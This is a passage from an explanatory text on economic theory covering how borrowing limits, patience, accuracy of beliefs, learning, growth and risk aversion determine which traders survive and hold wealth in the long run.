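If households can also sell all of their future wages, markets are complete. A household's wealth then includes the present value of those wages, and under logarithmic utility it spends the fraction 1 − β of this larger total. The impatient household ends up selling its future wages to the patient one, just as it sold its shares in the fund.

Bewley (1982), in *An integration of equilibrium theory and turnpike theory*, analysed this case for a finite number of consumers who live for ever. Consumption tends to zero for everyone except the most patient. The impatient household still earns 35 units a year from work, but must pay almost all of it to its creditors. It therefore does much worse in the long run than under Becker's ban on borrowing, where it loses only its capital.

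Most real borrowing lies between these extremes. Becker, Borissov and Dubey (2015), in *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing*, let each household borrow up to the present value of its next N periods of wages. Their model again has a single stationary equilibrium, in which the most patient household owns all the capital and is owed all the other households' debts, while everyone else has borrowed as much as the rule allows. Total capital and total consumption are the same for every N, so looser credit only changes how consumption is divided among households.

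The impatient household's consumption can be worked out from its debt. If it earns a wage w and the interest rate is r, its debt is w(1 − β_P^N)/r, because 1/(1 + r) = β_P in the stationary equilibrium. Paying the interest takes w(1 − β_P^N) a year, so its consumption is

c_I = w β_P^N.

The table applies this to the example with a wage of 35.

| Years of future wages a household can borrow against | Impatient household's debt | Its yearly consumption | Patient household's consumption |
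|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 35.0 | 65.0 |
| 10 | 331 | 31.7 | 68.3 |
| 50 | 1,369 | 21.2 | 78.8 |
| 100 | 2,197 | 12.8 | 87.2 |
| No limit | 3,465 | 0 | 100.0 |

In the stationary equilibrium, being able to borrow against ten years of wages lowers the impatient household's consumption by only about a tenth. The household would have to pledge a century or more of wages to come close to Bewley's outcome, and few lenders would accept that from a person. Becker, Borissov and Dubey connect their result with the economist Irving Fisher's 1930 argument that lending between people of unequal patience redistributes wealth.

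The table does not show how the household used the money it borrowed. Suppose one impatient household, too small to affect the interest rate, can borrow against all its future wages at 1 per cent. Under logarithmic utility, it will consume 175 units in the first year, and its consumption will not fall below its wage of 35 for about 39 years. Judged by its preferences at the start, this plan is as good as consuming a constant 80 units a year. If all impatient households borrowed at once, they would drive up the interest rate and gain less.

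Hayashi points out that complete markets also pass a common test of fairness if everyone starts with equal capital and earnings. Each household could then have afforded any other household's lifetime consumption, so none prefers another's to its own. Hayashi still finds the long-run inequality troubling, especially between families.

Hayashi then lets families spend resources on becoming more patient, for instance through education. Not all poorer families catch up this way, because the model has a threshold that depends on both wealth and patience. Families that start above it invest in patience and save more. Those that start below it stop investing, become less patient and lose their wealth. Small differences at the start can therefore produce the same two classes.

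### Getting to the stationary equilibrium

Becker's theorem describes a stationary equilibrium but does not show that the economy will reach it. In 2013 the economists Tapan Mitra and Gerhard Sorger answered this question for Ramsey's version of the model, in which time is continuous. Becker, Borissov and Dubey cite Mitra and Sorger's proof that the most patient household ends up with all the capital in every equilibrium. The economy approaches its stationary equilibrium from any starting point, and the impatient households run out of capital at some finite date.

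An impatient worker runs out of capital at a finite date because of wages. In the fund, the impatient principal never sells its last share because it would then have nothing to consume. A worker with no capital can still live on a wage, and so need not keep a small reserve for ever. For example, a household with logarithmic utility, a discount factor of 0.95 and savings worth ten years of wages will spend all its savings in about 20 years if it earns 1 per cent interest.

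Mitra and Sorger also proved that every equilibrium in their model is efficient, meaning that no one could increase total consumption at one time without reducing it at another. The ban on borrowing therefore does not cause the economy as a whole to waste capital. The equilibria can't be Pareto-optimal, however, since the impatient households keep consuming their wages and the ban still prevents mutually beneficial loans.

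In models with separate periods, such as years, the outcome is less certain. The most patient household ends up with all the capital if the total stock settles down, but the stock may keep fluctuating. Becker (2006), in *Equilibrium Dynamics with Many Agents*, reports an example by Michael Stern in which the most patient household does not end up with all the capital. Becker, Dubey and Mitra (2014), in *On Ramsey equilibrium*, construct an example in which that household falls back to owning no capital again and again, for ever, leaving less patient households with the entire stock at those times. This equilibrium is also inefficient.

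Such examples depend on how capital income changes as the capital stock grows. More capital lowers the return on each unit, and if firms can't easily use capital in place of labour, the return may fall so sharply that total capital income falls. Suppose a capital stock of K produces 100K/(25 + K) units. When the stock rises from 25 to 50, output rises from 50 to about 67. Wages rise from 25 to about 44, but capital income falls from 25 to about 22.

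A patient household that has just saved a lot may have less income than before. It then saves less, capital becomes scarce, and the return on capital jumps. Wages move in the opposite direction, so even impatient workers have a reason to save when wages are high if they expect low wages and a high return the next year. An economy that moves back and forth like this may never settle into the pattern Ramsey described.

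An early theorem ruled this out by assuming that total capital income always rises with the capital stock. Becker, Dubey and Mitra showed that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the largest income any one household could have, which is all the capital income plus its own wage, rises with the stock. In the numerical example with two households sharing the wages equally, this income rises from 37.5 to 44.4 as the stock grows, so the weaker condition holds although the older one fails. With 20 households, each gets so little of the higher wages that the largest possible income falls from 26.3 to 24.4, and neither condition holds.

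Mitra and Sorger don't need such a condition because households in continuous time can adjust their saving at every moment, so the capital stock can't jump from scarce to plentiful between one decision and the next. Timing also matters in discrete-time models. Becker, Borissov and Dubey mention an unpublished proof from 2011 that the capital stock settles down if firms pay wages at the start of each period instead of the end.

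The counterexamples pose a limited threat to Ramsey's conjecture. Under the Cobb-Douglas production function, one of the most common in economics, capital receives a constant share of output, so capital income always rises with the stock. The counterexamples also often assume that capital wears out completely within each period. If most of it lasted into the next period, the owner of a larger stock would usually have more to spend even if the return fell.

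The most patient household can dominate even when the economy cycles. Becker, Borissov and Dubey found an economy in which households can borrow against two periods of wages and the capital stock alternates forever between two levels. The most patient household owns all the capital at both levels, and the equilibrium is efficient.

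## How accurate beliefs compete with patience in markets

Saving and lending move wealth towards patient traders even when everyone agrees about the future. Traders who disagree also bet against each other, and over time these bets move wealth towards whoever has the more accurate beliefs. For example, suppose that someone tosses a coin every year and the fund goes on paying 100 units whatever the result. The two principals can bet on the toss by trading claims that pay one unit of the good after heads or one unit after tails.

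### The market selection hypothesis

Long before anyone proved it, economists argued that markets eliminate participants who are mistaken. They first made this argument about firms. Armen Alchian wrote in 1950 that the firms that survive are those that make profits, whether through reasoning or luck. Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms that do not maximise profits lose resources, so economists may treat the survivors as if they did maximise them. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) makes clear that Alchian had claimed less. A firm only has to beat its actual competitors to survive, so even the survivors may fall short of maximising profits.

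In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner made a similar case for financial markets. Cootner reasoned that people who forecast better than average will accumulate wealth, which gives their forecasts more influence and brings prices closer to true values. This is the market selection hypothesis, which covers both who ends up with the wealth and how accurate prices become.

Cootner assumes that good forecasters keep their gains. A brilliant forecaster who spends every gain never becomes rich, so the hypothesis also depends on how much people save.

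### From fixed rules to chosen savings

In 1992 Blume and Easley studied traders who follow two fixed rules. One sets the fraction of wealth a trader saves, and the other divides those savings among claims on different events. The market favours the trader whose two rules together give the highest expected growth rate of wealth share. No trader can do better than one who saves at the highest rate in the market and divides the savings in proportion to the true probabilities. If exactly one trader does this, that trader eventually owns everything. Gamblers call this way of dividing savings the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

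The result was a problem for Friedman's argument because many rational people don't follow the Kelly rule, which suits someone with logarithmic utility. A trader with a different attitude to risk may know the true probabilities and still choose another portfolio, and someone following a less rational rule can then drive that trader out of the market.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. Among traders with the same discount factor, those who make accurate predictions end up with the wealth and the others disappear. This result restored much of the market selection hypothesis, but only for equally patient traders. It therefore doesn't show that more patient traders win, or how large a prediction error greater patience could make up for.

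Blume and Easley's 2006 theorem, which the first section introduced, covers both patience and accuracy.

Blume and Easley give a reason why accuracy should matter so much when traders are equally patient. Someone who is certain that a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time believes that an endless series of tosses with 50 per cent heads cannot happen. They would therefore trade away everything they would own if such a series occurred, in exchange for more consumption in the series they think possible. If the coin is fair, a series with 50 per cent heads does occur, and the trade leaves them with nothing.

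### A survival index

A single number can combine patience and accuracy when each year's event is independent of the others and no trader changes their beliefs. Let p(s) be the true probability of event s in any year, and let q_i(s) be the probability trader i gives it. Let n_s be the number of times s has happened by year t. The probability trader i gave in advance to the whole history up to year t is the product of q_i(s)^(n_s) over all events.

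A Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, each calculated with that trader's own beliefs. (An optimal policy for an AI agent with several principals would contain the same bets.) The weight on trader i's utility after a given history is therefore λ_i β_i^t times the probability that i gave to that history. For traders 1 and 2, the first-order condition becomes

u_1′(c_1) / u_2′(c_2) = (λ_2/λ_1) (β_2/β_1)^t Π_s [q_2(s)/q_1(s)]^(n_s).

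Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the average yearly growth of this ratio:

(1/t) log[u_1′(c_1)/u_2′(c_2)] = (1/t) log(λ_2/λ_1) + log β_2 − log β_1 + Σ_s (n_s/t) [log q_2(s) − log q_1(s)].

The term with the welfare weights tends to zero because it is a constant divided by t. By the law of large numbers, the observed frequency n_s/t tends to the true probability p(s), apart from freak histories with a total probability of zero. The last sum therefore tends to

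Σ_s p(s) [log q_2(s) − log q_1(s)] = D_1 − D_2, where D_i = Σ_s p(s) log[p(s)/q_i(s)].

D_i is the relative entropy of the truth with respect to trader i's belief. It is zero if the belief is correct and positive otherwise. The average growth rate of the ratio thus tends to

(log β_2 − D_2) − (log β_1 − D_1).

Each bracket is a trader's survival index, log β_i − D_i. If trader 2 has the higher index, the ratio of marginal utilities grows without limit. As in the fund, trader 1 then vanishes if total resources are bounded. Only traders with the highest index can survive.

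Since log β_i is minus the discount rate ρ_i, the index equals −(ρ_i + D_i). A lasting error in beliefs therefore has the same effect on survival as a higher discount rate. Initial wealth and attitudes to risk don't appear in the index. The argument requires every trader to give some probability to each event that can happen, because a trader who rules one out holds nothing that pays off in that event and is left with no wealth if it occurs.

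According to a corollary in *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley's 2006 draft, the beliefs of the trader with the "minimal" index determine long-run prices. By the draft's own definition of the index, the word must be "maximal", and *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) corrects it. The error can easily confuse readers because some other authors, such as Hongjun Yan in a 2008 model of growing economies, define an index in which the trader with the lowest value survives.

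### What patience is worth in errors

Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95 differ by log(0.99/0.95), or 0.041 a year. For a fair coin and a trader who gives heads the probability q, the relative entropy is

D = −½ log[4q(1 − q)].

Setting D equal to 0.041 gives q = 0.64. A patient trader who always believes that a fair coin lands heads 64 per cent of the time therefore ties with an impatient trader who has the probability right, and the impatient trader vanishes if the patient trader's error is any smaller.

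The next table shows this exchange rate for a patient trader with a discount factor of 0.99. An accurate rival drives the patient trader out if the rival's discount factor is above the value in the last column, and vanishes if it is below.

| Patient trader's probability of heads | Relative entropy per toss | Discount factor at which an accurate rival ties |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.990 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 0.985 |
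| 60% | 0.020 | 0.970 |
| 64% | 0.041 | 0.950 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 0.907 |
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.511 | 0.594 |

Small errors in belief put a trader at little disadvantage because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error. If the true probability is 50 per cent, moving from a belief of 55 per cent to one of 60 per cent doubles the error and roughly quadruples the relative entropy.

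How much error patience can offset also depends on how often people bet, because the advantage of patience accumulates with each year, while losses from a wrong belief accumulate with each toss. With monthly instead of yearly tosses and the same error each time, the patient trader ties at a believed probability of 54 per cent. With daily tosses, the limit is below 51 per cent. Patience therefore makes up for mistakes about rare or slow events, such as the chance of a bad decade, much better than for mistakes about things traders bet on daily.

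The second half of the market selection hypothesis, that prices end up right, can therefore fail even in complete markets. Blume and Easley show that when total resources are constant and one trader consumes nearly all of them, relative prices approach that trader's beliefs. If the patient trader thinks a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, a claim that pays on heads will eventually cost about 60 per cent as much as a claim that pays either way. A less patient trader who knows the coin is fair can profit from this price, but spends the profits too fast to correct it.

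### Luck and high returns

The index describes an average, so luck can keep the trader with the higher index behind for a long time. Suppose the patient trader believes heads has a 60 per cent chance, the impatient trader's belief is accurate, and both have logarithmic utility and equal starting wealth. The patient trader's index is higher by 0.021. Each year, the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the impatient trader's rises by 25 per cent after heads and falls by 17 per cent after tails. The patient trader still has a 14 per cent chance of being behind after 100 years and a 2 per cent chance after 400 years.

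High average returns are also a poor guide to survival. In two papers from 1990 and 1991, J. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that "noise traders", who act on mistaken beliefs, can earn more on average than well-informed traders because they take more risk. Blume and Easley examined this argument in their 2008 survey, using a coin bet that pays two units for each unit placed on the correct side. If the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, an accurate trader puts 60 per cent of the stake on heads and 40 per cent on tails, for an expected gain of 4 per cent a round. An overconfident trader puts 90 per cent on heads and 10 per cent on tails, for an expected gain of 16 per cent.

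Over many rounds, though, gains and losses multiply. Leaving consumption aside, the accurate trader's wealth typically grows by about 2 per cent a round. The overconfident trader's wealth typically shrinks by 25 per cent a round, because each tail takes four-fifths of it. The overconfident trader's average wealth is high because of a few very lucky histories.

De Long and colleagues replied that if each noise trader takes separate risks, most will fail, but a lucky few may grow fast enough to increase the group's share of wealth. Blume and Easley answered that this argument confuses two limits. With a fixed number of traders, every noise trader's luck eventually runs out, and the group's share tends to zero. The group's share grows only if the number of traders goes to infinity before time does.

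*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) studies that other limit, a continuum of traders in which no single trader has any weight. In such an economy attitudes to risk do affect survival, and the market can favour lucky traders with incorrect beliefs over skilled ones. Prices can become efficient even when the accurate traders do not survive. Real markets are finite, so Blume and Easley's result eventually applies to them, but a very large market might resemble the continuum for a long time first.

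### Wealth that updates like a probability

Under logarithmic utility, trade redistributes wealth in exactly the way that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, redistributes probability. A trader with logarithmic utility divides savings among claims in proportion to their own probabilities. If all traders are equally patient, the relative price of a claim on event s is the average of their probabilities for s, weighted by their shares of wealth, r_j. When s happens, trader i's share changes to

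r_i′ = r_i q_i(s) / Σ_j r_j q_j(s).

A statistician choosing between several hypotheses assigns probability r_i to hypothesis i. If hypothesis i implies that s happens with probability q_i(s), the statistician updates r_i by the same formula after seeing s.

For example, suppose two traders with equal wealth are betting on a coin. The first thinks the chance of heads is 50 per cent, and the second thinks it is 70 per cent. A claim on heads has a relative price of 60 per cent. If the coin lands heads, the first trader's share of wealth falls to 41.7 per cent, the second's rises to 58.3 per cent, and the relative price of heads on the next toss rises to 61.7 per cent. A statistician who initially thought the two traders equally likely to be right would also put the chance of heads at 61.7 per cent after seeing the toss, although neither trader's belief has changed.

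*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) shows this at work in a simulation.

The 2012 simulation had 100 bettors with equal wealth, each with a fixed belief about the probability of success, drawn at random between 0 and 1. After 15 rounds with 10 successes, the richest bettors had beliefs near two-thirds. Wealth was distributed across the possible probabilities in the same way as the belief of a statistician who had seen the same rounds and had started by treating every probability as equally likely.

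If discount factors differ, each trader's term in the formula also contains β_i:

r_i′ = r_i β_i q_i(s) / Σ_j r_j β_j q_j(s).

The market then resembles a statistician who adds a little evidence for the patient trader's hypothesis every year, however the coin lands.

Even without this bias, selection can only pick from the beliefs that traders bring to the market. If one trader overestimates the chance of heads and another underestimates it, the average of their beliefs might be very accurate, but it is lost when selection removes one of the traders. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* tries to avoid this by letting some traders rely on the market consensus in a way that is not fully rational. Under certain conditions, prices can then be more accurate than any single trader's beliefs.

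### Traders who tie

A trader must have the highest survival index to survive, but having it isn't always enough. When the patient trader believes heads has a 64 per cent chance and the accurate rival has a discount factor of 0.95, their indices are equal. Under logarithmic utility, each head multiplies the patient trader's wealth relative to the rival's by about 1.34, and each tail divides it by the same number. The logarithm of this ratio is a random walk with no drift. It keeps returning to its starting point and moves arbitrarily far in both directions, so each trader repeatedly goes from owning nearly everything to owning nearly nothing. Both survive, and the price of heads keeps moving between 50 and 64 per cent.

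With more possible events, a trader can tie for the highest index and still vanish. In an example with a fair four-sided die instead of the coin, four patient traders each give a different face a probability of about 39 per cent and each of the other faces about 20 per cent. A fifth trader knows that the die is fair but has a discount factor of 0.95. All five have the same index.

The accurate trader nevertheless vanishes. For each throw by which a face exceeds its expected count, its backer's wealth relative to the accurate trader's is multiplied by about 1.9. After many throws, some face is nearly always well ahead, so one of the four backers is far richer than the accurate trader. The accurate trader could recover only if all four counts returned close to balance. With four faces, the counts form a random walk in three dimensions, which eventually moves away from balance and never returns.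 With three faces, the walk has two dimensions and keeps returning, so an accurate trader in the same position would survive, but would have a noticeable share of consumption only in a fraction of years that shrinks toward zero.

Blume and Easley's draft represents each trader's belief as a point whose coordinates are the logarithms of the odds between events. It proves the general result that with four or more events, a tied trader vanishes if their point lies strictly inside the shape formed by the other tied traders' points. The 2008 survey by Blume and Easley adds that this can't happen if all traders are equally patient. Tied traders are then equally inaccurate, and none of their points can lie between the others. So a tied trader who vanishes is always more accurate, and less patient, than at least one survivor.

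Exact ties are unlikely among people with arbitrary beliefs and discount factors. Near-ties are more plausible, and they would produce the same swings in wealth and prices for long periods.

### Traders who learn

Only an unusually stubborn trader would still put the probability of heads at 64 per cent after seeing a thousand tosses of a fair coin. If traders learn, their errors shrink, which changes how accuracy competes with patience.

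Suppose a trader starts out treating every value of the coin's bias as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. If 50 of the first 100 tosses are heads, the learner's wealth will have fallen by a factor of about 8 relative to that of an equally patient trader who knew from the start that the coin was fair. This factor grows only as the square root of the number of tosses, but the learner still vanishes in the end. Blume and Easley show that the same happens to a learner who has more unknown quantities to estimate than another, and so learns more slowly, even though both arrive at the truth.

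These results assume equal patience. If the learner has a discount factor of 0.99 and the informed trader one of 0.95, patience alone multiplies the learner's relative wealth by about 62 over 100 years, far more than the factor of 8 lost through learning. The learner's lead keeps widening because the advantage of patience grows exponentially and the loss from learning does not. Only persistent errors can offset greater patience in the long run.

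The calculation holds for this simple case, but general theorems about unequal patience and learning need care. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to a theorem in Blume and Easley's 2006 article that was meant to give a condition guaranteeing that a trader vanishes. The derivation of the survival index above does not rely on that theorem.

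Computer scientists usually judge learning by regret. An investor's regret after T rounds is the gap between the logarithm of their wealth and the logarithm of the wealth that the best fixed portfolio, chosen with hindsight, would have produced. With a "no-regret" algorithm, regret grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Such algorithms need no assumptions about how events arise.

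Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, connected regret with survival. When two investors reinvest all their wealth in the same complete market, the following holds after every round:

log(wealth of n / wealth of m) = regret of m − regret of n + a constant.

The constant depends only on their initial wealth. An investor therefore survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount, a much stricter standard than low average regret. An investor who knows the true probabilities has expected regret below a fixed limit, as does a Bayesian who chooses among a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. A learner whose regret grows like the logarithm of T, the number of rounds, is excellent by the usual measure, but its share of wealth shrinks toward zero when it competes with either of them. If the regret is ½ log T, the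 learner's relative wealth falls to about a hundredth after 10,000 rounds.

The Bayesian eventually loses its advantage if its list of hypotheses misses the truth, however narrowly. Its regret then grows in proportion to T, and its market share falls to zero against any no-regret learner. When the best hypothesis on the list is off by ε, Easley and colleagues estimate that the Bayesian keeps more than half the market for a time of at most order 1/ε² against a rival with constant regret. Against slower learners it can last longer, up to order 1/ε⁴ if the rival's regret grows like the square root of T. Even a Bayesian with the right list can fail, because its beliefs never settle if each update randomly gives slightly too much or too little weight to new evidence, with no bias on average.

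After each round t, one proposed repair adds a small amount of probability, proportional to 1/t², to every hypothesis so that none is effectively ruled out. Regret then stays bounded, with high probability, if the true probabilities never change, and grows only logarithmically if they shift a few times among the listed hypotheses. The other repair starts with the Bayesian's portfolio and switches permanently to a no-regret algorithm if the Bayesian falls too far behind.

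Easley and colleagues also describe a version with consumption, in which all agents have the same discount factor. If the discount factors differed, patience would add (log β_n − log β_m)T to the right-hand side of the equation. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.95, this term exceeds even a regret of √T after about 590 rounds, so a patient no-regret learner would eventually drive out an impatient trader who had known the truth from the start. A Bayesian with a faulty list has no such guarantee, because an error that causes the same loss every round adds up in proportion to T, just as the advantage from patience does, and either can be larger.

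### Influence on prices without wealth

A trader who will vanish can still affect today's prices, especially the prices of claims on the distant future. In the example of the fund and the yearly coin toss, with logarithmic utility, trader i sets aside the fraction (1 − β_i)β_i^T of their wealth for year T on the first day and spreads it over possible histories in proportion to their beliefs. Today's relative price of a claim on heads in year T is therefore an average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by λ_i β_i^T, the effective weights that would divide the fund in year T if nobody disagreed.

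Suppose the patient trader believes heads has an 80 per cent chance, the accurate trader is impatient, and the two start with equal wealth. After 100 years with 50 heads, the patient trader's error has left them with about a hundred-millionth of the accurate trader's wealth. On the first day, however, the patient trader has 92.5 per cent of the effective weight for year 100, so a claim on heads in that year has a relative price of 78 per cent. Just before the toss, the price will probably be very close to 50 per cent. Patience therefore largely determines the early price of a distant event, even when the more accurate trader will hold nearly all the wealth by the time it happens.

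In *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, Majumdar (2026) studies a related gap between wealth and influence in a growing economy with two equally patient investors. One forecasts growth correctly, while the other, the dogmatist, is sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic. The dogmatist's share of consumption tends to zero exactly when total disagreement, the running sum of squared errors, grows without limit. But how much the dogmatist's beliefs affect long-dated bonds depends on net disagreement, in which errors in opposite directions cancel.

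In one of Majumdar's examples, the dogmatist's growth forecast swings between 4.5 percentage points too high and 4.5 too low over a 20-year cycle. The dogmatist starts with 5 per cent of consumption. With logarithmic utility, the model's formulas imply that this share will typically fall to about 0.6 per cent within a century. Yet the dogmatist's weight in today's price of a bond that pays out in 100 years is still 5 per cent. For other maturities, this weight moves between about 4.4 and 5.7 per cent and never converges, however distant the payment.

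This is because a bond pays in every possible future, including those in which the dogmatist turns out to be right and becomes rich. Such futures are unlikely, but today's price still reflects them. Low-growth futures affect the price more than their probability alone would suggest, because an extra unit of consumption is worth most when consumption is scarce. A pessimist's beliefs can therefore have more influence on bond prices as maturity lengthens.

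In Majumdar's other main example, the dogmatist is always too pessimistic, by 3.4 percentage points at first and by less and less over time. This investor also vanishes, yet the pessimistic beliefs completely determine how the market values payments in the limit of very long maturities. This effect can't be seen in bond yields, because as maturity grows, the yield approaches what it would be if everyone forecast correctly.

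The limit is far off in this case. The dogmatist's weight rises from 5 per cent to only 6.7 per cent for a 30-year bond, which raises the bond's price by 1.8 per cent, and the weight would reach one half only for a bond of about 2,000 years. The dogmatist also vanishes slowly, and the ratio of the two investors' consumption typically falls by only 16 per cent in the first thousand years. The cyclical example is stronger evidence that influence can outlast wealth, because most of the dogmatist's consumption share in that example is gone within a century.

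## How growth and attitudes to risk change who survives

The fund in the earlier examples pays 100 units every year, so only patience and accurate beliefs determine who survives. Most economies grow, and in a growing economy survival also depends on relative risk aversion (γ). The most patient party therefore does not always end up with nearly everything.

### Why a rich future matters less to some

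Relative risk aversion, γ, affects saving even when nothing is uncertain. If consumption grows at 2 per cent a year, it doubles in about 35 years. Before any discount for delay, an extra unit of consumption then is worth half as much as one today to someone with γ = 1, and a quarter as much to someone with γ = 2. The person with γ = 2 therefore has less reason to save for a richer future and behaves as if they were less patient.

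This effect can't build up when total resources stay within fixed bounds. For example, someone who consumes most of a constant total has about the same marginal utility in year 1,000 as in year 100, whatever their γ, while the discount for delay keeps compounding. In an economy that grows forever, both effects compound.

Growth alone does not help the impatient party, because only a difference in γ can offset a difference in patience. If both parties have the same constant γ, the ratio of their consumption doesn't depend on their total consumption, so the shares calculated earlier for the fund would be the same if its payments grew.

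### The index with growth

Let Y_t be total resources in year t and g the average yearly growth of log Y_t. If trader i were alone in the economy, the value today of an extra unit delivered in year t would be proportional to

M_i(t) = e^(−ρ_i t) Z_i(t) Y_t^(−γ_i),

where Z_i(t) is the probability trader i gave to the events up to year t, divided by their true probability. The logarithm of Z_i falls on average by the relative entropy D_i each year, as in the coin example. The logarithm of M_i therefore falls on average by

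ρ_i + γ_i g + D_i.

When all traders share one market, they face a common price M(t), and the first-order condition makes trader i's share of total consumption proportional to (M_i/M)^(1/γ_i). No share can exceed one, so M can't fall faster than the slowest-falling M_i. If a trader's M_i falls faster than the slowest one, M_i/M tends to zero and so does the trader's share, which means only traders with the lowest sum survive.

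Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, reached this result for investors who disagree about the economy's growth rate. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, derived a more general index that includes Yan's model as a special case. If true growth averages μ with volatility σ, and investor i believes that it averages μ_i, the index is

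ρ_i + γ_i (μ − σ²/2) + ½ [(μ_i − μ)/σ]².

The middle term contains μ − σ²/2 because volatility reduces compound growth, and the last term is the yearly relative entropy. The party with the lowest index survives. Reversing the sign gives log β_i − γ_i g − D_i, and the party with the highest value then survives, as in the previous section. When g = 0, this reversed index is identical to the previous section's.

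The next table compares a patient party with ρ = 1 per cent and γ = 2 and an impatient one with ρ = 3 per cent and γ = 1. Both have accurate beliefs, and growth is certain.

| Growth | Patient party's ρ + γg | Impatient party's ρ + γg | Who dominates | Long-run growth of the other's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 3% | Patient | −2% |
| 1% | 3% | 4% | Patient | 0% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% | Neither | – |
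| 3% | 7% | 6% | Impatient | 2.5% |
| 4% | 9% | 7% | Impatient | 3% |

The party with the highest index survives. At 2 per cent growth, both parties have an index of −0.05, so their shares stay constant. If growth were risky, their shares would fluctuate, and the party with the lower γ would gain share in booms. Above 2 per cent, the impatient party survives. In a shrinking economy, a higher γ, meaning greater risk aversion, becomes an advantage.

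The last column matters for anyone worried about the losers. When the total grows without limit, economists usually judge survival by a party's share. Kwon and Larsen (2025) point out in *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities* that a party's share can tend to zero while its consumption does not. At 3 per cent growth, the patient party's share tends to zero even though it grows 2.5 per cent richer every year.

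### How long elimination takes

These changes are slow. If the two parties in the table start with equal consumption and growth is 3 per cent, the patient one still has 35 per cent of the total after a century and 23 per cent after two. At 1 per cent growth, its share rises to 67 per cent after a century and 82 per cent after two.

In Yan's calibrations, where all investors have the same preferences, the market is likewise "excessively slow" in eliminating mistaken beliefs. QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives figures for one such case, in which an optimist overestimates growth by a tenth of its volatility, or 0.2 percentage points if volatility is 2 per cent. If the optimist and an accurate rival start from equal positions, the rival has a 76 per cent chance of being ahead after 200 years, 87 per cent after 500 and 94 per cent after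 1,000.

Yan also found that a slight difference in preferences can allow an investor with a large and lasting error to dominate. Suppose that two investors are equally patient, growth averages 2 per cent, and one has a γ of 1.5 and the other a γ of 2. The difference in γ gives the less risk-averse investor an advantage of one percentage point in the index. That investor can therefore misjudge growth for ever by up to 0.14 times its volatility and still drive out an accurate rival. This limit is 0.28 percentage points if volatility is 2 per cent, but 2.1 points if volatility is 15 per cent, because the same error harms an investor's survival less when growth is more volatile.

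Learning doesn't always remove such errors. In Muraviev's model, the true growth rate keeps changing, and investors estimate it partly from a public signal. In one numerical case, the signal's true correlation with changes in growth is 0.5. An investor who dismisses the signal as noise drives out one who believes the correlation is above 8/9, so trusting an informative signal too much can be worse for survival than ignoring it.

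### Risk aversion that rises with consumption

The index assumes that each party's relative risk aversion, γ, stays constant as the party grows richer. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) drops this assumption for traders who have the same utility function but different beliefs. It proves that the trader with more accurate beliefs dominates if either total resources or relative risk aversion stays below a ceiling. If neither has a ceiling, both traders may survive, and in one example their shares become equal even though their disagreement keeps growing.

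A gap in patience enters their first-order condition in the same way as a gap in accuracy. Under exponential utility, relative risk aversion rises in proportion to consumption. In the earlier example with this utility function, the gap between the patient and impatient principals' consumption grew by about two units a year until the impatient one had nothing left. If the fund's payments grow by 2 per cent a year instead, this consumption gap eventually becomes small compared with the total. The patient principal's share peaks at about 69 per cent around year 50, falls to 54 per cent by year 200 and tends to one half.

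This is a limited threat to the usual result, because it arises only if someone who becomes a hundred times richer also becomes a hundred times more averse to gambling a given fraction of their consumption. But it means that the outcome in the very long run depends on how people will behave at levels of wealth nobody has yet observed.

### Keeping up with others

People may also judge their consumption against a standard that others set. Muraviev includes this by dividing an investor's consumption by a standard of living based on the economy's past output. A number h measures how strongly output affects the standard, with h = 0 giving ordinary utility. As the economy grows, the rising standard changes how much an extra unit is worth, and γ in the index becomes

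γ + (1 − γ)h.

If γ is above 1, a stronger attachment to the standard lowers this effective risk aversion. The investor has to save or take risks to avoid falling behind, which helps survival in a growing economy. Suppose both parties in the tie at 2 per cent growth have h = 0.5. The patient party's effective γ falls from 2 to 1.5, while the impatient party's stays at 1. The patient party's sum is now 4 per cent and the impatient party's is 5 per cent, so the patient party dominates.

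At h = 1 everyone has an effective γ of 1, so among people with accurate beliefs only patience determines who survives, whatever the growth rate. Comparison with others can therefore restore the advantage of patience that growth took away. When h is above 1, the usual effect reverses and growth favours the more risk-averse.

### Separating risk from timing

Under standard utility, γ determines both how much people dislike gambles and how unwilling they are to let consumption vary between years. The intertemporal elasticity of substitution, ψ, measures willingness to shift consumption over time. When the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a person's planned consumption growth rises by ψ percentage points. Under standard utility, ψ must equal 1/γ. Recursive preferences, which Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin developed in 1989, allow any combination of γ and ψ.

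In QuantEcon's formula for the interest rate under these preferences, growth multiplies 1/ψ, not γ. With certain growth and a single type of person, the rate is ρ + g/ψ. The patient party in the growth table therefore loses its advantage because it dislikes uneven consumption over time, not because of its attitude to gambles.

Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, studied two investors who have identical recursive preferences, including equal patience, but permanently disagree about growth. Under standard utility, the investor with more accurate beliefs would dominate. Under recursive preferences, the less accurate investor may dominate, both may survive, or either may dominate depending on luck.

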